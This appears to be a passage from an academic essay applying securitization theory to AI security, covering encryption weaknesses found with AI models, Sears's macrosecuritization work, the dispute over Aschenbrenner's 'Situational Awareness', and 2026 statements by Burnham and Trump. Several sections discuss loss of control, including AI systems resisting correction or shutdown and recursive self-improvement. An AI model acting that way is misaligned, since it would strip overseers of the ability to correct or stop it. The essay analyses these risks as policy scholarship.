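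The countermeasures are better evidence on whether AI needs its own sector. The main remedy is new encryption, which governments already wanted because of quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch, once several years away, to the first half of 2027, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised other organisations to act urgently. The remedy would be the same if a human mathematician had found the weaknesses. Only the companies' controls on their models, including safeguards against helping to develop new attacks, are specific to AI. The case for an AI sector would be stronger if governments began to impose such controls as emergency measures.

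Probably no one has securitized these weaknesses, because speeding up a planned upgrade is ordinary policy, though the secrecy is less ordinary. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency learned of the discovery through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but declined to identify the algorithms. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office accepted that the risk could be serious but called it neither imminent nor pervasive.

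Outsiders could not tell at first which research the NSA meant, because Anthropic had just published separate work on the mathematics behind the newer standards. NIST assessed that work and said on 3 December, in the *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), that it remained confident in its standards.

This is an almost pure case of technification. Experts in two companies and a few agencies know what is wrong, and everyone else learns only what to install. Withholding the details is reasonable because they would help attackers, but it also leaves the public unable to judge whether the warnings were too strong or too weak.

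### How actors combine the sectors

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde expected threats to overlap. They separated the sectors for study but argued, in the eighth chapter of their book, that actors put them back together. A government weighs threats from all the sectors against one another and may answer a threat in one sector with pressure in another. Olteanu cites their example of Turkey, which felt threatened by Syria over the Kurdish question and responded with economic measures. Governments also have to divide money and attention among the sectors. In the encryption case, a defence ministry and a finance ministry might want the same engineers at the same time, and their government would have to decide whose systems came first. An analyst could study how the government combined the sectors in making that choice without deciding where AI belongs.

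This answer works best if sectors are lenses rather than real divisions of society. One of the sociological theories that Albert and Buzan considered treats society as a set of systems of communication. On that theory, securitization always takes place inside the political system, whatever its subject, and the sectors partly reflect specialisation within politics. Applied to AI, the theory would mean that an AI sector exists once politics develops a specialised branch for AI security, with its own institutions and habits of argument. The AI security institutes that some governments have founded could be the beginning of such a branch.

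If sectors are only lenses, a new one has to show something the others don't. In the encryption case, an AI lens would add rather little to a cyber lens, mainly that the discovery and the warning both came from the companies.

### Whether civilian and military matters can still be separated

A more radical objection is to the distinctions the whole scheme relies on. *Security Rendered Total* (2027) is the abstract of a talk that the British International Studies Association (BISA) has scheduled for 12 January 2027. It argues that the Copenhagen School, like the older theories it set out to widen, assumes that civilian matters can in principle be distinguished from military ones. Dual-use technologies, which serve both purposes, and hostile operations short of war have undermined that assumption. As a result, the abstract claims, securitization has become indistinguishable from desecuritization.

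Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are said to make this worse. Security work has involved both framing, which determines what people recognise as a threat, and the routine practice of professionals who act on it. The abstract argues that a model does both in a single calculation. For instance, a system that screens visa applications might define what a suspicious traveller looks like while picking out the suspects. Officials keep formal oversight but stop exercising judgement, deferring to the model because its predictions seem better than theirs.

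The sectors hold up fairly well against this objection. They never required a technology to be either civilian or military, so a chip with both uses can be analysed in several sectors as easily as a gas pipeline can. People also still dispute the line between civilian and military use. Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over which military uses a commercial model should serve.

Securitization theory is more exposed, because it needs a speaker and an audience. If a model labels thousands of travellers as dangerous during routine processing, no minister makes a speech and the public has nothing to reject. The experts Hansen and Nissenbaum describe also kept issues away from public debate, but they were identifiable people whose claims others could dispute. The abstract gives no case in which a model has replaced the whole process, so this remains a hypothesis about where security work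 may be going.

### Sorting by cause or by political rank

Other schemes sort AI dangers by cause rather than by what they threaten. Boulanin and colleagues divide them into misuse, accidents and structural effects. The Federation of American Scientists also works from causes. After workshops with over 300 participants, it concluded that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". It treats risk as the product of threat (the actors who could do harm, with their intentions and capabilities), vulnerability (the weaknesses that let them succeed) and consequence (the resulting damage). Bringing any one of the three close to zero therefore removes most of the risk.

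For the encryption weaknesses, the formula gives clearer guidance than the sectors do. Governments can do little about how many hostile groups want to read secret messages, but they can remove the vulnerability by replacing the encryption. The formula helps less in deciding whose losses matter. Stolen war plans and stolen medical records are both consequences, and an official who ranks one above the other has chosen a referent object. The categories can also overlap, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges. If people lose oversight of a powerful AI system, the vulnerability becomes a threat.

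*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) sorts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across many fields, by political rank. Scholars of international relations have traditionally called national survival "high politics" and matters such as trade "low politics". Max therefore separates "low-AGI", which companies sell to the public under outside regulation, from "high-AGI", which states develop in secret for defence and intelligence. Governments and companies struggle over the boundary between low-AGI and high-AGI. When the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, it moved a commercial product into high politics.

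The encryption discovery seems to have crossed the same boundary. Two companies tested their own models, and knowledge of the results passed into classified channels. Max's scheme describes this change of control better than the five sectors do. It is less suited to threats against a language or a river, unless a state decides that its own survival is involved. The two schemes are compatible, since moving an issue into high politics is close to securitizing it, and analysts can then use the sectors to identify what the government says it is protecting.

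Max also predicts where securitization will fail. People who use commercial AI every day know its limits, so they resist abstract warnings about it. Hardly anyone has experience of a rival state's secret systems, so warnings about those meet little resistance. Hansen and Nissenbaum expected familiarity to have nearly the opposite effect, because everyday trouble with computers makes a large disaster easier to imagine. The difference may depend on what people have experienced, since a victim of fraud has more reason to believe a warning than someone whose software works well. Max's argument is theoretical and does not test this.

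Max also forecasts that cooperation on commercial AI can continue indefinitely alongside secret military competition. He bases this on Tom Casier's 2020 study of the European Union and Russia, which found that trade, energy supplies and academic exchanges had continued through years of political crisis. Max calls that arrangement a stable equilibrium. But Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Europe then gave up most of its Russian energy imports. If relations between Europe and Russia are a guide to AI, commercial cooperation may last only until the rivalry turns into war.

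## AI as a threat to humanity as a whole

Some of the gravest warnings about AI concern loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. If those systems were powerful enough, sorting the damage into sectors would add little. If they could not be switched off, armies could no longer defend anyone and governments would have lost their authority. Economies, nations and the environment would all depend on what the systems did. On this view, the level of the threatened object matters more than the sector, because a danger to humanity also endangers every smaller referent object.

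Writers on AI risk usually reserve "existential threat" for threats of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, while the Copenhagen School uses the term for a threat to the survival of any referent object. The narrower meaning became widely known in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

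### Why humanity is hard to securitize

*Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) gives two reasons why the "limited collectivities" of the 1998 book, such as states and nations, are easier to securitize than humanity. First, groups of this size readily see one another as threats, while it is difficult to find an audience for security claims about individuals or the whole world. Second, a clearly defined outsider strengthens a group's sense of identity, and humanity has no such outsider.

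In the same article, a macrosecuritization has a larger referent object, such as a civilisation or all humanity, and also organises smaller security claims beneath it. The Cold War is the standard example. Governments on either side could present a local rebellion as part of the global struggle, and the larger conflict often kept local rivalries in check. Buzan and Wæver called such a pattern of linked claims a security constellation.

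The Cold War, however, set one part of humanity against another. Macrosecuritization therefore allows humanity to be the referent object but does not make that likely. Loss of control to AI might make it more likely, since a hostile AI system, unlike a warming climate, would be an outsider to everyone. But nobody has yet had to fight such an adversary, and governments have long feared one another.

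### Sears on the nation and humanity

In *Existential security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed a security policy for humanity to address dangers that people create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. Existential security would protect humankind over many generations, whereas national security protects the state and human security protects individuals. Sears still expected states to provide much of this protection, together with global institutions, but through mutual restraint and resilience.

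His 2023 dissertation at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, asked why states so seldom act this way. It covered ten cases:

- the international control of atomic energy
- the spread of nuclear weapons
- biological weapons
- the ozone hole
- nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight
- global warming
- the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons
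- AI
- the climate emergency
- the loss of biodiversity

In Sears's account, the great powers are both the main securitizing actors and the most important audience. Macrosecuritization fails when they do not agree that a danger to humanity takes priority, usually because of a competing claim about the nation's survival. Protecting humanity requires restraint and some limits on sovereignty, whereas protecting the nation usually means deterrence and military strength.

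Atomic energy shows how governments can act on the second claim rather than the first. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan, and leading scientists supported the idea. But the Americans already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop building its own until they gave theirs up. Each government thought falling behind was the greater danger. Countries have also had at least partial success in cooperating against shared threats, including the response to the ozone hole and the treaties against biological weapons and nuclear proliferation.

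Sears counted a macrosecuritization as a failure if states did not do enough to reduce the danger. That definition does not establish why states fell short, so his argument depends on these historical cases to show that national securitization was the cause. But rivalry between great powers could have produced both the talk of national survival and the failure to agree.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. They offer another explanation for these failures, which they connect with time because such warnings require people to imagine that humanity's future may be finite.

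*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but puts more weight on timing and incentives. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity, and by the time most recognised the danger, giving the weapons up had become difficult. Nuclear deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer, which benefits people alive now, while later generations bear much of the risk that it will eventually fail. A disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has about a 64% chance of occurring at least once in 50 years, yet in any single year a government can reasonably expect to avoid it.

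*My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* suggests that AI may follow the same path. Each step towards a dangerous system could look profitable and fairly safe, even if the whole series was reckless. Companies could be tempted to take these steps even without rivalry between states, so better relations between the great powers might not be enough to stop them.

### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

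A paper on AI and great power politics was still a proposal when Sears died in 2023, according to the tribute *Nathan Sears*. Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, took up the subject in 2024 in a critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness". Aschenbrenner was a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm. His essay predicted that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years. He wanted the American government to take charge of building it before China did.

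Futerman read Aschenbrenner's essay as a securitizing move on behalf of the United States. The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Futerman found that only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three describe a race with China. Aschenbrenner does speak of protecting the "free world", but Futerman thought this would amount to national securitization in practice, as it often had in the Cold War. The essay's choice of enemy is stronger evidence than these word counts, since a writer can take a danger seriously without naming it often. Aschenbrenner's worst fear was that China or another adversary would steal the key technology, whereas people who speak for humanity usually treat superintelligence itself as the enemy.

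Aschenbrenner presented the race as inevitable. Futerman replied that such predictions help bring the race about, because a government that believes its survival depends on winning will race even if nobody else does, and will find it hard to consider a pause or a joint international project. Futerman also saw a danger of war. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner expected, a rival might attack before the system was finished.

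Aschenbrenner's best answer is that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months on safety at the decisive moment, which it could not do with a lead of one or two months. Futerman doubted that a government would use its lead this way. During the Cold War, American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed.

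Readers more sympathetic to Aschenbrenner asked what alternative remained if the great powers would accept neither a pause nor security for humanity. Futerman pointed to technical standards, safety tests and legal obligations, which governments can adopt through ordinary politics. These measures would preserve some protection, but relying on them means accepting that macrosecuritization may be unachievable, and Futerman did not claim to have shown otherwise.

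### When national security helps everyone

The 25 American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied show a similar split. The texts came from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and The New York Times. The researchers labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each appeared.

Government bodies differed sharply in how much they used the language of threat or risk. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times in its 2019 interim report. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes in that report but only 1.60% in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. "Regulation", which was common in the order, made up only 3.34% of the codes in the report. The simplest explanation is the commission's focus on security.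 Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also considered a political explanation, since most of the threat-based texts dated from Donald Trump's first presidency and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they found the evidence inconclusive.

Most of the technical and scientific texts were written on behalf of humanity, though some, such as Aschenbrenner's essay, were written on behalf of the nation. The Center for AI Safety's statement framed AI as a threat. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, warned of equally grave dangers but proposed managing them through research and international rules.

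The study covers only 25 texts, selected partly because they discussed security, so it cannot establish how common each way of speaking is. It also cannot show whether audiences were convinced. Its more useful contribution is an argument about policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see more good in national securitization than Futerman does. A government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons might require companies to limit what their models can do in biology, and this would make other countries safer too. Rules to stop China from stealing the most advanced American models would also make it harder for terrorists to obtain them.

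In other cases the two levels conflict. A state that wants a military advantage from AI will probably take more risks to get it, and might even attack a rival's data centres if the rival seems close to a decisive breakthrough. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the referent object matters less than which danger a government fears and how it responds. A government that fears the technology may protect everyone for selfish reasons, while one that mainly fears losing the race is likely to speed up.

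The history of biological weapons fits the view that national security and humanity's security are intertwined better than the view that states must choose between them. States first gave up their programmes for reasons of national security, and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. But the convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) likewise treats the two as intertwined in nuclear politics, since a state that ignores threats to civilisation also fails to secure its own survival. Lewis-Jones recommends better relations between the great powers and a move towards "common security", in which rivals seek safety together.

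Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favor conventional policy, and point out that Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on training and test results, much as governments regulate aircraft and medicines. But they also think that a system to register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. If preventing loss of control takes such a system, conventional policy may not be enough.

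### Who would speak for humanity

Securitization gives power to whoever can declare an emergency. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, an article that shares Sears's title, ask who would hold that power if the referent object were all of humanity. They regard Sears's framework as itself a securitizing move. States have often used force in the name of humanity or civilisation, and those who spoke for humanity sometimes excluded people they called savages. Today's most powerful governments could likewise present their own interests as everyone's. Hobson and Corry warn of "a global security elite" working within existing international hierarchies.

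Hobson and Corry's second objection is that if risks to humanity justify exceptional measures, those measures could become permanent and reach into every part of life. A threat is direct and close, so an emergency can end when the threat does. Risks are possibilities, and there is always another one to prevent. Hobson and Corry cite the "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a catastrophic technology.

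Sears's emphasis on mutual restraint is a partial answer to Hobson and Corry's objection, because a treaty that limits the great powers differs from one that lets them police everyone else. Futerman adds that halting the most advanced AI development would directly affect far fewer people than emergency action on climate change. National securitization also empowers security elites, so the objection is not by itself a reason to prefer it to securitization on behalf of humanity. The objection is weaker against a limit on a few companies' largest models than against surveillance of everyone who owns a computer, because the limit is much easier to reconcile with free societies.

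Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, question whether the danger is plausible enough to justify such attention. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and selected 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many compared AI with humans as if the two were competitors, and some assumed that machines would become conscious without explaining how. Others calculated probabilities of catastrophe from very uncertain premises, which Bareis and colleagues think makes speculation look precise. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and political conditions that AI development depends on.

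These are serious faults in the papers, but not all of them are evidence against the danger. A system could resist correction without being conscious if it had a goal that people's interference would frustrate and enough ability to prevent that interference. The selection also leaves out most technical research on AI safety, which appears at conferences or in companies' own reports, and the search is more than two years old. In one of the sceptical papers that Bareis and colleagues cite with approval, David Thorstad argued that slowing hardware progress and falling research productivity made runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely. AI has since advanced much faster than his argument would suggest.

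Bareis and colleagues are more persuasive about who benefits from the warnings. When companies describe their products as a possible danger to humanity, they also advertise how powerful those products are, and a focus on distant catastrophe can draw attention away from present harms. But Bareis and colleagues go too far in treating Trump's alliance with Elon Musk as the most striking example of existential-risk thinking combined with political power, since Trump dismissed that thinking altogether in September 2026.

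### Burnham and Trump in autumn 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was close to a tipping point. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, thought it possible but not certain that AI would outpace people's ability to control it. The institute also found no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

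Classifying Burnham's and Trump's statements requires interpretation, since neither used the language of securitization theory. Burnham's comes close to a securitizing move on behalf of humanity. Burnham spoke with urgency, warned of a point of no return and insisted that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", but spoke of "significant harm" and did not claim that humans might go extinct. The Copenhagen School also accepts threats to humanity's "essential quality of existence", which could include control over AI, though Burnham did not make that connection explicitly.

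The audience whose acceptance matters is the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027. Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit that November, so they have not yet had to accept or reject it. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would rest on four principles: human oversight, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and use for good purposes. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but that does not show that the companies accepted emergency limits.

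None of the measures was exceptional. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the plan for a G20 agreement was already public in September, so the November warning did not produce it. The new committee might still pass Floyd's looser test.

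The firmest legal duties that Burnham announced were for national protection. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, the government promised to pass a bill requiring essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. For protecting humanity as a whole, Burnham proposed principles to negotiate rather than enforceable rules. This fits Sears's account of which referent object states find easier to protect, although a government can legislate at home much faster than it can reach a global agreement.

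Trump's statements are easier to interpret if he is first treated as part of the audience for security claims made on behalf of humanity. He plainly rejected those claims. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In a social media post the same month, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

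Trump has made a different kind of move, on behalf of the nation. ABC News reports that he has made winning the AI race against China a top priority for national and economic security. Many American officials and lawmakers already fear China's AI, so they are receptive to this claim. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge brings AI closer to the security services, but a task force is an ordinary tool of government, not an exceptional measure.

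By November Trump had softened his tone, accepting that AI posed a danger to manage but still ranking it below the race with China. Reuters quoted him in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

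Sears's theory would predict Trump's condition, which is the main obstacle to Burnham's compact. The condition also leaves room for an agreement, because limits that bound China equally would not put the United States behind. Such an agreement would have to overcome the lack of trust that led Buzan to think states could not regulate military AI. Shared rules for reporting incidents would be easier to accept than a cap on development, since a country that followed them while its rival cheated would lose much less.
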